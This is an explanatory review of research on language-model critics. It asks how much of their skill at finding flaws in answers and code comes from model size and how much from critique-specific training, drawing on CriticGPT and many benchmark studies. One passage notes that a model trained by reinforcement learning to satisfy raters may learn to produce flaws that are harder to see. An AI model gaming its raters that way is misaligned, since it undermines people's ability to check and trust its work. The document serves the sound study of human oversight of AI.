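# How much of a language model's ability to critique comes from dedicated training and how much from size

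## What a critic does and how its skill is measured

A critic is a language model that reads a question and a proposed answer and writes down what is wrong with the answer. Developers use critics to help people check text and code that a person would be slow to check alone, and to tell a second model how to revise its work. A critic's skill can come from its size or from dedicated training. A larger model has learned from more text and may recognise more mistakes without special preparation. Developers can also train a model, often a much smaller one, to write critiques. How much of the skill comes from each determines whether a research group can build a good critic on modest hardware or has to pay for the largest model on the market.

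The task took its present form in 2022, when Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). One of their examples uses a story about a king that ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve". The question asks for a summary of the setting, and the answer places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game", and a revised answer then puts the kingdom in Minecraft. Critics of computer code work the same way, except that they usually attach each comment to a quoted piece of the program. CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues built from a model of the GPT-4 family (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024), uses this format.

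People want critics because human checking is unreliable. Chatbot developers rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, so a rater who overlooks an error rewards it. When one labeler in the study by Saunders and colleagues wrote a summary with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, other labelers working alone found that flaw 27% of the time. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors critiques of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". In 24% of cases, the critique exposed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without critiques marked such answers down only 6% of the time. The 24% appears to cover only answers in which the critic had already reported something, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. The problem persists with newer systems. In *EduPanel*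 (2026), a study of an AI system that grades teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors the researchers planted in its output and objected to 10% of the correct output.

### Critiques, verdicts and scores

A critique has to name the flaw in an answer. Many studies of "critique ability" measure something narrower, such as how well a model works as a judge or a discriminator. A judge gives a score, a preference between two answers, or a verdict of correct or incorrect, with or without written reasons. A discriminator gives only the verdict on whether an answer is flawed. A model can reach the right verdict while naming the wrong flaw or none.

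For *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to assess critiques from CriticBench, an earlier benchmark that counts a critique as good whenever its verdict is right. People disagreed with the benchmark's grade in about two in five cases. In 26% of all cases they thought the critique was poor although its verdict was right, and in another 15% they thought it was good although its verdict was wrong.

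A judge can reach the correct verdict for unsound reasons, and this matters a great deal when comparing models of different sizes. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who writes that a presentation went terribly. One reply offers comfort and the other lectures on the amygdala. The judge correctly picks the comforting reply, but its reason is that the reply has bullet points. *R-Align* measures how often correct verdicts rest on unsound reasons. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct picked the right answer 72.8% of the time and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode 76.0%. But 44.8% of the small model's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, against 11.7% of GPT-5's. Training can also raise accuracy while making the reasons worse. When the team rewarded a 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts, its accuracy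 rose from 74.1% to 75.5% and its share of unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and graded the matches, and it came out best on the resulting measure, though the team did check its grading against human annotators.

Models that judge AI agents show a similar gap. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), experienced data scientists reviewed the errors that models flagged in the work of customer-service and coding agents. The best judge pointed to a real error about 88% of the time and explained it correctly about 65% of the time.

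### What counts as scale

Scale means the size of the underlying model. Researchers usually give it in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, or in pre-training compute, the calculation done in the first phase of training, when the model learns to predict text. McAleese and colleagues state each model's size as a fraction of the compute that went into GPT-4. Saunders and colleagues could not compare their five models directly, partly because the pre-training data differed, so they measured scale by each model's error on held-out training examples.

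Parameter counts have become harder to interpret since then because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for any given word. OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B differ sixfold in total parameters, but Pisupati and colleagues list their active parameters as 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion. In the HelpSteer3 comparison by Lai and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B gave unsound reasons for 37.9% of its correct verdicts, close to the 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. GPT-OSS-120B's low active count may partly explain this similarity, though the two models differ in many other ways. Outsiders can only assume that proprietary models such as GPT-5 are large.

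### How developers train a critic

The baseline in most studies is a prompted model, a general assistant that is told to criticise but has had no training for that task. Its developers have normally already trained it with general RLHF. Critique-specific training is any further training whose examples or rewards concern writing critiques.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example critiques. Saunders and colleagues paid people to write the examples. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) instead used GPT-5 to write them for critics of 4 to 9 billion parameters. The team dropped near-duplicates and every example on which two other large models did not agree with GPT-5's score, which left about 1.2 million. A small critic trained this way gets some of its skill from a large model, so its success is weak evidence that size does not matter.

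Preference training uses pairs of critiques, one better than the other. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better critique relative to the worse one. In *Retrieval is Not Enough* (2025), the better critique comes from a stronger model. *IF-CRITIC* (2025) samples critiques from its own fine-tuned critic and builds pairs that differ only in the passages where the judgments conflict. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) pairs explanations that reach the same correct verdict, one with better support than the other.

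RLHF for critics adds a reward model that learns to predict people's ratings of sampled critiques. Developers then train the critic to write critiques that this model scores highly. CriticGPT is the best-known example.

A newer approach rewards a critique if a revision based on it succeeds, so no one has to rate critiques. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the critic writes several critiques of one program, a second model revises the program after each, and a critique is rewarded if the revised program passes the tests. Where no tests exist, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of revisions that a judge prefers to the original answer. However, in the experiments of *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic that learned only from the success of revisions became overly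 conservative and steered the other model towards leaving its answers alone. The reward in *RefCritic* (2025) therefore also covers the critic's own verdict.

### What the measures catch and miss

The simplest measure is to ask people how helpful a critique is. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors four critiques of the same code side by side, without saying who or what had written them, and had them rate each from 1 to 7. These ratings reflect style as well as substance. Contractors may also be unable to confirm an obscure complaint, or may not notice that a critique has missed an important flaw. This is a problem because people wanted critics to catch the flaws that raters overlook.

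A firmer test counts how often the critic names a flaw that the researchers already know about. CriticGPT was tested on two kinds. Inserted bugs are errors that contractors deliberately added to working code. They are harder to spot and more severe on average, but they do not resemble the errors models naturally make. Detected bugs are a model's own errors that a human rater caught, so they are natural but easier to spot, since a person has already found each one. In mathematics, *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar test, in which the critic must name the first wrong step in a solution. None of these tests gives credit for a real flaw that is missing from the reference. They also favour long critiques, because a critic that makes more claims is more likely to name the known flaw.

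So a study also needs to count false and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues asked separately about invented bugs and about nitpicks. Used alone, this count has the opposite bias, because it favours a critic that writes almost nothing. *Counsel* had annotators check only the errors that a judge had flagged, which saves a great deal of labour but does not penalise the judge for errors it overlooks. Changing one setting in the search that selects CriticGPT's comments trades missed bugs against invented ones, so a single rate cannot rank two critics. A critique may also contain a false statement that its main argument does not need, so *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) scores strength and correctness separately.

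Agreement with reference scores is easy to measure automatically, but its meaning depends on who wrote the references. Du and colleagues report that their trained critic with 7 billion parameters reaches a correlation of 0.95 with the reference scores, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.92. GPT-5 wrote those references, and the same process produced the critic's training examples. The result shows that a small model can learn a particular grading habit very closely, but not whether it finds more real flaws than GPT-5. The team also scores the critic's written reasons by their similarity to GPT-5's, so a sound objection that GPT-5 did not raise would count against the critic.

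The last common measure is refinement, the success of the revised answer. It doesn't require anyone to define a good critique, but the overall pass rate can hide differences between critics. On a set of competitive programming problems, Xie and colleagues found that 8.36% of programs passed after revision, whether the critiques came from the generating model itself or from a version trained by SFT. The trained critic had repaired more broken programs (3.52% of the total against 2.30%) but had also broken more working ones (3.03% against 1.82%). A model may also ignore the critique and solve the problem afresh, and Tang and colleagues had to screen out such cases.

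How much a critique improves an answer also depends on the reviser's ability. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) changed one model at a time. They found that a judge rated larger critics' critiques higher, but those critiques led to little extra improvement in the answers. A larger reviser improved the answers considerably more from the same critiques. Critiques that a judge prefers can even lead to worse revisions. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the critiques a judge preferred, the success of revisions based on its critiques fell slightly, from 75.8 to 72.9 on their 100-point measure.

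### The comparison a clean answer needs

To separate training from size, a study needs four critics: a small model and a large one from the same family, each with and without critique-specific training. The difference between the small model's results with and without that training is the effect of training, and the difference between the large and small models' results without it is the effect of size. The large model's result with critique training shows whether the two effects add up or whether one makes the other unnecessary.

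| Models and measure | Small, untrained | Small, trained | Large, untrained | Large, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters; correlation with reference scores (Du and colleagues) | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.81 | none |
| Llama-2, 7 and 70 billion; success of revisions, 0–100 (Yu and colleagues) | 70.8 | 81.1 | 72.4 | none |
| Llama-3, 8 and 70 billion; the same measure (Yu and colleagues) | 75.8 | 84.3 | 82.2 | none |

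Headline results often include only the two middle columns. Kim and colleagues, for example, report that their trained critic with 8 billion parameters outperforms a prompted model with 120 billion. This comparison omits the small model before training and the large model after it. The gap between the two remaining critics is the effect of training minus the effect of size, so neither effect can be recovered from it. In the Llama-3 row, the first column shows that training added 8.5 points and size added 6.4, so the small trained critic beats the large prompted one by 2.1 points. That gap alone could suggest that training did little. In the Llama-2 row the lead is 8.7 points, and almost all of it comes from training, because moving from 7 to 70 billion parameters added only 1.6.

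All three rows still lack the last cell, the result for the large model after training. If training a 70-billion-parameter critic also added about 8 points, anyone who could afford the larger model would have good reason to train it. If training added almost nothing, the small trained critic would already be close to the best available. The measure also needs enough range to show the difference. A trained Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters could improve on the small one's correlation by at most 0.05, however much better its critiques were.

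Other conditions also have to stay fixed across the four cells, such as how much a model reasons before it answers and how much general training it has had. In the HelpSteer3 results of Lai and colleagues, the version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length gave unsound reasons for 34.9% of its correct verdicts, ten points fewer than the same-size version without such reasoning. The ChatGPT that McAleese and colleagues first used as their baseline without critic training had received far more data and compute after pre-training than CriticGPT, so they trained a reduced ChatGPT as a fairer baseline.

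## Size sweeps: what a larger model adds

In a size sweep, researchers give the same task to models of different sizes and keep the training or the prompt the same. If the larger models write better critiques, size is a plausible reason. Sweeps are easy to run because they need only a family of models and a test. But models in a family usually differ in more than size, and many of the tests score only the model's verdict rather than its full critique.

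### Critics trained on the same human data

In an early sweep in 2022, Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned five pre-trained models on the same human-written data for topic-based summarisation, in which a person asks about one aspect of a text and the model answers in up to a paragraph. Each model learned to write summaries, say whether a summary had a flaw, and critique it. The team measured scale by each model's error after fine-tuning, which tracked parameter count closely among the models they could compare directly.

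The main test had each model criticise its own summaries. This gets harder as models grow, because larger models make fewer obvious mistakes. Labelers found nothing to criticise in less than 15% of the weakest models' summaries, but in over 30% of the best models' summaries. They still rated the larger models' self-critiques as helpful more often. The result held when the team counted only summaries where the labelers had found a flaw themselves. The team also had models criticise each other's summaries. Larger models were better critics and their summaries were harder to criticise, but their skill as critics grew faster than that difficulty.

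Part of the trend could come from the training data, which contained more critiques of larger models' summaries, though the team thought this effect was minimal. Larger models also generally did better, but less consistently, on four synthetic tasks where a program could check every critique exactly: adding six-digit numbers, solving logic formulas, alphabetising words and answering reading-comprehension questions. Each model had learned from a different set of wrong answers on these tasks, so training differed across sizes here too.

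The team wrote that it had "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend". It also did not know whether the trend would hold if both the model that answers and the model that criticises were trained with reinforcement learning. This uncertainty matters more now that developers routinely use reinforcement learning, because a model that learns to satisfy its raters may also learn to produce flaws that are harder to see.

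Every model in the sweep had critique training, so the sweep shows what size adds to a trained critic. The study has little evidence about critics without that training, beyond a comparison in which the best critic beat prompted InstructGPT models.

### Whether the critiques helped people

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether critiques help people find flaws. They asked labelers to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the team's best model, with duplicates removed. The labelers with critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. On model-written summaries, they found a flaw in 78% of cases and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 54% and 5.6 for labelers working alone.

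Labelers could have produced this result by accepting bad suggestions, so the team checked it on the summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Critiques raised the share of these flaws that labelers found from 27% to 45%, with a standard error of about 5 points on each figure. The people who wrote the flawed summaries accepted 71% of the critiques from labelers with help as valid, and 73% from labelers without it, so the help produced more critiques of about the same quality. However, most of the extra flaws were minor, and labelers with help still missed more than half of the hidden ones.

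The experiment shows that a critic can help people check answers, but it did not vary the critic's size. The only evidence that a larger critic would help them more comes from the helpfulness ratings in the sweep.

### Prompted models in 2023 and since

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, compared models of different sizes without any critique training. The models came from the PaLM-2, LLaMA and LLaMA-2 families and had only learned to predict text. They also included ChatGPT for reference. Each model was given a few worked examples, then had to analyse an answer for flaws and say whether it was correct. The answers came from mathematics word problems, code completion and questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. The team chose convincing wrong answers, such as the wrong answer a model gave most often.

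On the mathematics and misconception questions, every model of medium size or smaller did about as well as guessing, and only the largest PaLM-2 model did clearly better. On code, even that model scored 54.14%, barely above chance. Luo and colleagues took these results as evidence that critique ability appears only in large enough models.

Size helped more with some kinds of mistakes than others. When PaLM-2 models judged their own answers, the larger ones did better on mathematics, but all sizes stayed near chance on the misconception questions. The team suggested that a model can catch an arithmetic slip by checking again, but that a false belief which causes a mistake also makes the model overlook it.

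The study scored only the final verdict, assuming that a model with a correct verdict had usually analysed the answer well. Lai and colleagues found correct verdicts with unsound reasons, which makes that assumption look weak, especially for small models.

The models in both sweeps are now obsolete, and developers have since put much more work into general training after pre-training, including training models to reason at length before they answer. *ProcessBench* (2024), which tests whether models can find wrong steps in mathematical solutions, already showed the effect of such training. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, was competitive with the proprietary GPT-4o, though it trailed OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini. In *DeepCritic* (2025), prompted models judged mathematical solutions better as their size increased. Models that had learned to reason from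 the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, also did substantially better, although that training was not about critique.

### Small judges today

Small models now do well on some verdict tasks without any training as judges. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from the LLaMA 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families. Each judge read a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and said whether the solution was correct. A program determined the true verdict by comparing the solution's final answer with the reference.

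The best judge was Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters. It agreed with the program 89.55% of the time across eight sets of questions on mathematics, science and general reasoning. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, reached 88.22%. The Qwen3 family gives the longest sweep:

| Qwen3 judge, billions of parameters | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an immediate verdict (%) | 67.92 | 84.11 | 87.56 | 88.96 | 89.51 |
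| Agreement after written reasoning (%) | 76.37 | 85.96 | 87.81 | 87.43 | 87.93 |

Almost all of the gain from size comes below 4 billion parameters. Going from 0.6 to 4 billion adds about 20 points when the judges give immediate verdicts, and going from 4 to 14 billion adds about 2. When the judges reason first, going from 4 to 14 billion adds only 0.1. Model family can matter more than size. With immediate verdicts, Phi-4-mini beat Qwen2.5-7B by almost 11 points with about half the parameters. Qwen2.5-7B was right 95.9% of the time on mathematics but only 58.7% on general reasoning, which Laddha and colleagues tentatively attribute to training that concentrated on mathematics.

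These are verdicts rather than critiques. Immediate verdicts were limited to ten tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), too few to explain a flaw. The judges also had the correct answer, so on mathematics questions the task came close to checking whether two results match. Laddha and colleagues describe judging without a reference answer as a distinct and harder task.

The agreement figures also need a baseline. On GSM8K, one of the mathematics sets, the two models that wrote the solutions solved 95% and 82% of the problems, so a judge that approved every solution would have agreed with the program about 89% of the time. The top judges reached 92% to 97% on mathematics, which left little room for improvement. The limit near 89% overall may be partly due to the questions, since a vote among three of the best judges added only 0.06 points, which suggests that they mostly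 fail on the same items.

In Laddha and colleagues' data, the gains from size on this task had nearly stopped by 4 billion parameters in the Qwen3 family. They conclude that reliable automated evaluation does not require large proprietary models, but this is broader than their data support. They tested no judge above 14 billion parameters and left out proprietary models because of cost and reproducibility, so they could not measure what a much larger judge would add.

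### Recognising a flaw and writing one

Size may help a model less with finding flaws, which a critic has to do, than with recognising flaws someone else has described. In *Where Research Ideation Begins*, Zhao, Cao and Ling (2026) compared the two skills in six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using the limitations of research papers. They took their reference limitations from later papers that cited the original, named one of its limitations and tried to address it.

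In the recognition test, a model saw eight possible limitations of a paper and had to pick the one that later work had taken up. Accuracy rose from 14.8% to 36.8% across the family, where guessing would give 12.5%. In the writing test, the model read the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion and wrote three limitations. A second model scored from 0 to 1 how well these covered the reference limitations, with partial credit. The scores stayed between 0.176 and 0.213 and showed no consistent trend. For each tenfold increase in parameters, recognition accuracy rose by about 13 points, while the writing score fell by 0.005, with a confidence interval that included zero.

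When Zhao and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model to write such limitations, its score rose from 0.210 to 0.485, so the flat trend is more likely due to missing training than to a limit of the test. But the reference includes only limitations that later researchers chose to work on, so a valid criticism that nobody pursued gets no credit. Predicting what other researchers will find worth fixing is also a different task from finding an error in an answer.

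In another study, larger models often did write better critiques of specific answers. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested models that read both images and text. GPT-4.1 scored each written critique from 0 to 10 by comparing it with a GPT-4o reference critique that counted as an 8.

| Family and parameters (billions) | Correct verdicts (%) | Score for the written critique |
|---|---|---|
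| Gemma-3, 4 | 54.6 | 5.4 |
| Gemma-3, 12 | 74.2 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-3, 27 | 78.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 | 77.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 | 82.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 | 83.4 | 6.9 |

Zeng and colleagues report that models in the same series improve consistently with size. The Gemma-3 results show this pattern, but the Qwen2.5-VL results do not, because the 72-billion-parameter model wrote worse critiques than the 32-billion one by this measure. The researchers also found that GPT-4.1 tends to give longer critiques higher scores, so the length of the 32-billion model's critiques may explain some of its lead. The two models' verdicts were almost equally accurate, so a sweep that scored only verdicts would have missed the difference in their critiques.

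### Finding where the error is

Size seems to matter most when a model has to locate an error without seeing the correct answer. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* applied the same kind of critique training to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and tested whether they could find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Their scores, which combine accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions and have a maximum of 100, were 12.5, 29.9 and 45.1, with no sign of the plateau that appeared in *SLMJury*. Larger models were also better at correcting the solutions. The method trains each model on critiques it wrote itself, so a larger model may have had better examples to learn from as well as more capacity to learn.

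Prompted models show a similar gap. In *MPBench* (2025), which uses reasoning problems with images, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 9.8 on finding the first error, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 24.8. Overall, the larger model scored 55.8 and the smaller one 45.7. But on tasks that involve searching for a solution step by step, the larger model's average was slightly lower, at 46.6 against 49.4.

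Finding the first error is also hard for strong models. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests whether models can review the steps of AI agents that use tools. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, the strongest model in the test, labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases. The results also suggest that smaller models have particular trouble locating errors in long, complex tasks.

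Some tasks show no benefit from size until the model is very large. *HALLMARK* (2026) asked models to tell real citations from fabricated ones without looking anything up. Four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, given the same prompt and settings, all labelled nearly every citation fabricated, with a median stated confidence of 0.95. On a correlation measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.090, 0.074, 0.047 and 0.073 in order of size. Qwen3-235B reached 0.358, but it was not part of the controlled sweep, so size may not be the only reason for its lead. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern, with smaller models near chance and a much larger one clearly better. Recognising a citation from memory depends on having learned about the paper, which may be why better general training did not lift the smaller models well above chance here.

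### What changes along with size

Comparisons between developers are the least informative about size, because developers' models also differ in training data, architecture and post-training. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models point out a flaw in what a user gives them without being asked to look for one. Models in the same family scored within 10 points of each other, while gaps between families could exceed 30 points. Qwen3-VL scored 38.7 with 8 billion parameters and 47.4 with 235 billion, a modest gain for a model about 30 times larger. The study attributes the differences between families to their training, which is plausible, but the comparison cannot show which part of the training was responsible.

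Two models of the same size can differ greatly as judges. Laddha and colleagues asked their judges to rate conversations from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with those of two much larger models. The correlation was 0.21 for Phi-4 and 0.57 for Phi-4-Reasoning. Both have 14 billion parameters and share a base model, and the main difference is Phi-4-Reasoning's further training in reasoning. In a sweep that compared only Phi-4-Reasoning with an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, some of the effect of that training would look like an effect of size.

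Comparing models within one family removes part of this problem. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested Qwen3 judges with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were not consistently more stable when the prompt was reworded. But models in the same family may not have had the same training. Developers can train the smaller models on the larger ones' outputs, which would make size look less important than it is, or put more effort into post-training the largest model, which would make size look more important.

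The prompt can also change the measured effect of size. In *SLMJury*, the smallest Qwen3 judge gained more than 8 points from reasoning before its verdict, while the largest lost 1.6. The gap between them therefore shrank from about 22 points with immediate verdicts to 12 with reasoning. Using the same prompt for every size makes a comparison easier to interpret, but the prompt does not affect every size equally.

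The open model families in these sweeps stop at 72 or 235 billion parameters, and outside researchers cannot extend the curves to proprietary models of unknown size.

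## Experiments that vary training and size separately

A few studies measure how much critique training adds by comparing a trained critic with a prompted model of the same size. Testing models of different sizes can't show this by itself. Some of the studies repeat the comparison at several sizes, which shows whether training matters more for small models than for large ones.

### One pre-trained model with two kinds of training

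Saunders and colleagues held size fixed by giving a single pre-trained model two kinds of further training. They trained one version as a critic, using the same SFT on human-written examples as in their size sweep. The other version had general training in the style of InstructGPT, OpenAI's assistant before ChatGPT, and no practice at the critique task. They prompted this second version either with only an instruction or with several worked examples.

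Labelers then judged critiques of summaries in which people had already found something to criticise. A critic can look helpful by listing trivial faults, so the labelers also marked whether each critique was clearly and unambiguously helpful. Human critiques did much better than the trained critic's, which did better than the prompted model's. But the team found the prompted model's critiques "surprisingly helpful", given that it had never trained on the task.

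The result shows the direction of the training effect, but its magnitude is harder to interpret. The critic had also learned to write the kind of summary it was criticising, so some of its lead may come from knowing the task rather than from skill at finding flaws. The study also tested trained critics at five sizes, but the only untrained critic it tested was its best pre-trained model. Without a small untrained model, it could not show whether training helps small models more.

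### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues repeated the comparison at several sizes. They started CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same pre-trained checkpoint, and did the same with both reward models. They kept the training method close to ChatGPT's to find out how much critique-specific training matters.

Contractors took programming answers from ChatGPT's RLHF pipeline that were each at least half Python, inserted subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. To make the bugs hard to find, the team gave contractors a critic model and asked them to check that it missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The team didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. Small discriminator models struggled to tell the edited code from the original.

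Although ChatGPT makes plenty of mistakes by itself, contractors inserted bugs so that they would know what a good critique of the code should mention. An ordinary answer comes with no such reference and may contain no serious mistakes. Agreement between contractors about the better of two critiques was low for ordinary poor answers and much higher when a description of an inserted bug was available.

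After inserting a bug, the same contractor rated four critiques of the edited code, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. Contractors tended to rate their own critique more highly than independent raters did, though they occasionally preferred a model's. The team collected ratings for several months, using models of several sizes, and merged them into one training set. Judging by the token counts in the paper, the set contains about 13,000 answers, around 7,300 of them with a human description of the bug. That is far less data than a general assistant learns from.

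The team then trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, using all the critique comparisons and as much of ChatGPT's general rating data as the available compute allowed. They optimised the critic against this reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the model changes at each step. Every prompt in this stage was a request for a critique, and fine-tuning the critic took less compute than fine-tuning ChatGPT.

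The complete CriticGPT also runs a search each time it reviews an answer. Every comment in its format begins with a quoted passage, so the search program opens a quotation to force the model to choose a passage and comment on it. The program samples four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then removes their endings, opens another quotation in each and samples four continuations of each. Four rounds produce 28 candidates, 4 in the first round and 8 in each of the others. The program returns the critique with the highest total of reward-model score and a bonus for each quoted passage.

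A larger bonus leads to longer critiques but also to more false or trivial complaints. The team tried four values, which gave CriticGPT an average of two to five comments per critique, and by default used a setting that averaged about four. The same search also made ChatGPT's critiques more complete, but it could not reduce ChatGPT's false complaints to CriticGPT's lowest levels.

Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. The team thinks the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because some did not know the relevant library and some bugs were very hard. Prompted ChatGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did, so, as in the 2022 study, a general model was already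 a useful critic before any critique training.

### The sweep over pre-training compute

The team trained critics of several sizes in the GPT-4 family and compared them with prompted ChatGPT models across the same size range. It left out the search, so the comparison covers only the effect of reinforcement learning on critiques. Contractors preferred the trained critic's critiques at every size. The trained critic also missed inserted bugs substantially less often, and larger models missed fewer than smaller ones. Critique length is unlikely to explain the trained critic's lead, because it was more concise than ChatGPT.

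Experiments that vary training and size separately include a large trained critic, which many comparisons leave out. Within the range tested, increasing model size did not remove the need for critique training.

The team then estimated how much larger a prompted model would have to be to miss as few inserted bugs as the trained critic, with no extra data and no other change to ChatGPT's training. A naive extrapolation gave around 30 times the pre-training compute. This factor, the compute-equivalent gain of critique training, lets a developer compare the cost of collecting critique data with the cost of a larger model.

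The calculation needs only two numbers. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute reduces the share of bugs that a prompted model misses by *d* percentage points. Suppose also that the trained critic misses *g* points fewer than a prompted model of the same size. The prompted model then has to grow by *g/d* tenfold steps to catch up, so the compute-equivalent gain is

10^(*g/d*).

For a gain of 30, *g/d* is the base-10 logarithm of 30, or about 1.48. The trained critic's lead is therefore equal to the effect of about one and a half tenfold increases in compute. If a tenfold increase made a difference of 10 points, the lead would be about 15 points.

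### How reliable the 30-times estimate is

Because *g/d* is an exponent, small errors in either number change the result a lot. In the example with a lead of about 15 points, the gain rises from 30 to about 70 if a tenfold increase in compute saves 8 points instead of 10, and falls to about 17 if it saves 12. The sweep measured both quantities from human ratings of a handful of models, so errors of this size are plausible.

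The formula also assumes that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the share of missed bugs by the same number of percentage points, which cannot continue indefinitely because the share cannot fall below zero. Suppose a prompted model misses 40% of bugs, a prompted model with ten times the compute misses 30%, and the small trained critic misses 25%. If each tenfold increase lowers the share by 10 points, the prompted model needs about 32 times the compute to match the critic. If each one instead removes a quarter of the remaining misses, it needs about 43 times. The true number could also be smaller, because prompted models might improve faster beyond the sizes the team tested.

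The estimate applies to inserted bugs, which most of the critic's training data also contained. The critic learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On bugs that ChatGPT had made, the trained critic's critiques without the search could be less complete than those of prompted ChatGPT. Measured by completeness on those bugs, *g* would be negative and the compute-equivalent gain less than one.

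The way contractors created the bugs may also have affected the comparison. Many of them tried to insert bugs that ChatGPT would miss, and the test bugs came from the same process. A test with many bugs that ChatGPT had already missed would make prompted ChatGPT look weaker than it is. Other contractors worked against an early version of CriticGPT, which would make CriticGPT look weaker instead, and it's unclear which effect was larger.

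Finally, the estimate dates from 2024 and assumes that only the amount of pre-training compute changes in ChatGPT's training. Newer models that reason at length find errors better even without critique training, so a prompted model today can partly catch up without more pre-training compute. An estimate based on current models could be much smaller than 30-fold or, if critique training has also improved, larger.

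These doubts are about the size of the number. The trained critic's lead at the sizes the team measured doesn't depend on any extrapolation.

### Which parts of the training mattered

McAleese and colleagues trained a reduced ChatGPT, with its own reward model, on a subset of ChatGPT's usual data to serve as a fairer baseline than the production version. They matched the length and settings of its training to CriticGPT's. They kept the version from this run that caught the most inserted bugs on validation data, which should favour the baseline.

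On bugs that human raters had caught in ChatGPT's own answers, CriticGPT found more of the real problems than the reduced ChatGPT and made fewer false complaints, even without its search. So with equal training effort, critique data produced a better code critic than general data did, even on bugs unlike most of those in its training.

The production ChatGPT also beat its reduced version as a critic on both kinds of bug. So general training made ChatGPT a better critic even though little or none of it was about critique. A model's critique skill therefore has at least three sources: pre-training, general training afterwards and critique training. A small critic and a large commercial assistant usually differ in all three.

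In another ablation, the team left out the inserted bugs and trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on inserted bugs, as expected, but also on natural bugs, which they should have been better prepared for. The team suspects that contractors disagreed too often without a reference bug, which gave the reward model poor data. The evidence is weaker here, because GPT-4 replaced the human raters in this evaluation and the result applies only to the compute budget the team had. But it suggests that training on critiques does not automatically improve a critic, and that noisy enough ratings can remove most of the benefit.

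### The best training method depends on size

If the benefit depends on the method, the best method may differ between small and large models. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) tested this in *Aletheia* with models that judge code. Each judge saw two to five programs for the same competitive programming problem and had to pick the only fully correct one without running any code. The judges had 1.5, 7 or 14 billion parameters, and nearly all started from models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. All were trained for the same number of steps.

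The full method trained the judge with reinforcement learning. The judge wrote out its reasoning and a choice, and received a reward when the choice was correct. It learned from its own latest outputs, including both successes and failures, and had room for long reasoning. The team then removed these features one at a time. The table shows the share of correct choices, averaged over four test sets. Random guessing would get 32.1%.

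| Training method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reinforcement learning | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| DPO on a fixed set of earlier outputs | 21.1 | 55.9 | 73.9 |
| Learning from successes only | 32.3 | 52.7 | 67.2 |
| Short reasoning | 35.4 | 50.1 | 54.3 |
| SFT on correct outputs | 18.7 | 39.9 | 58.6 |

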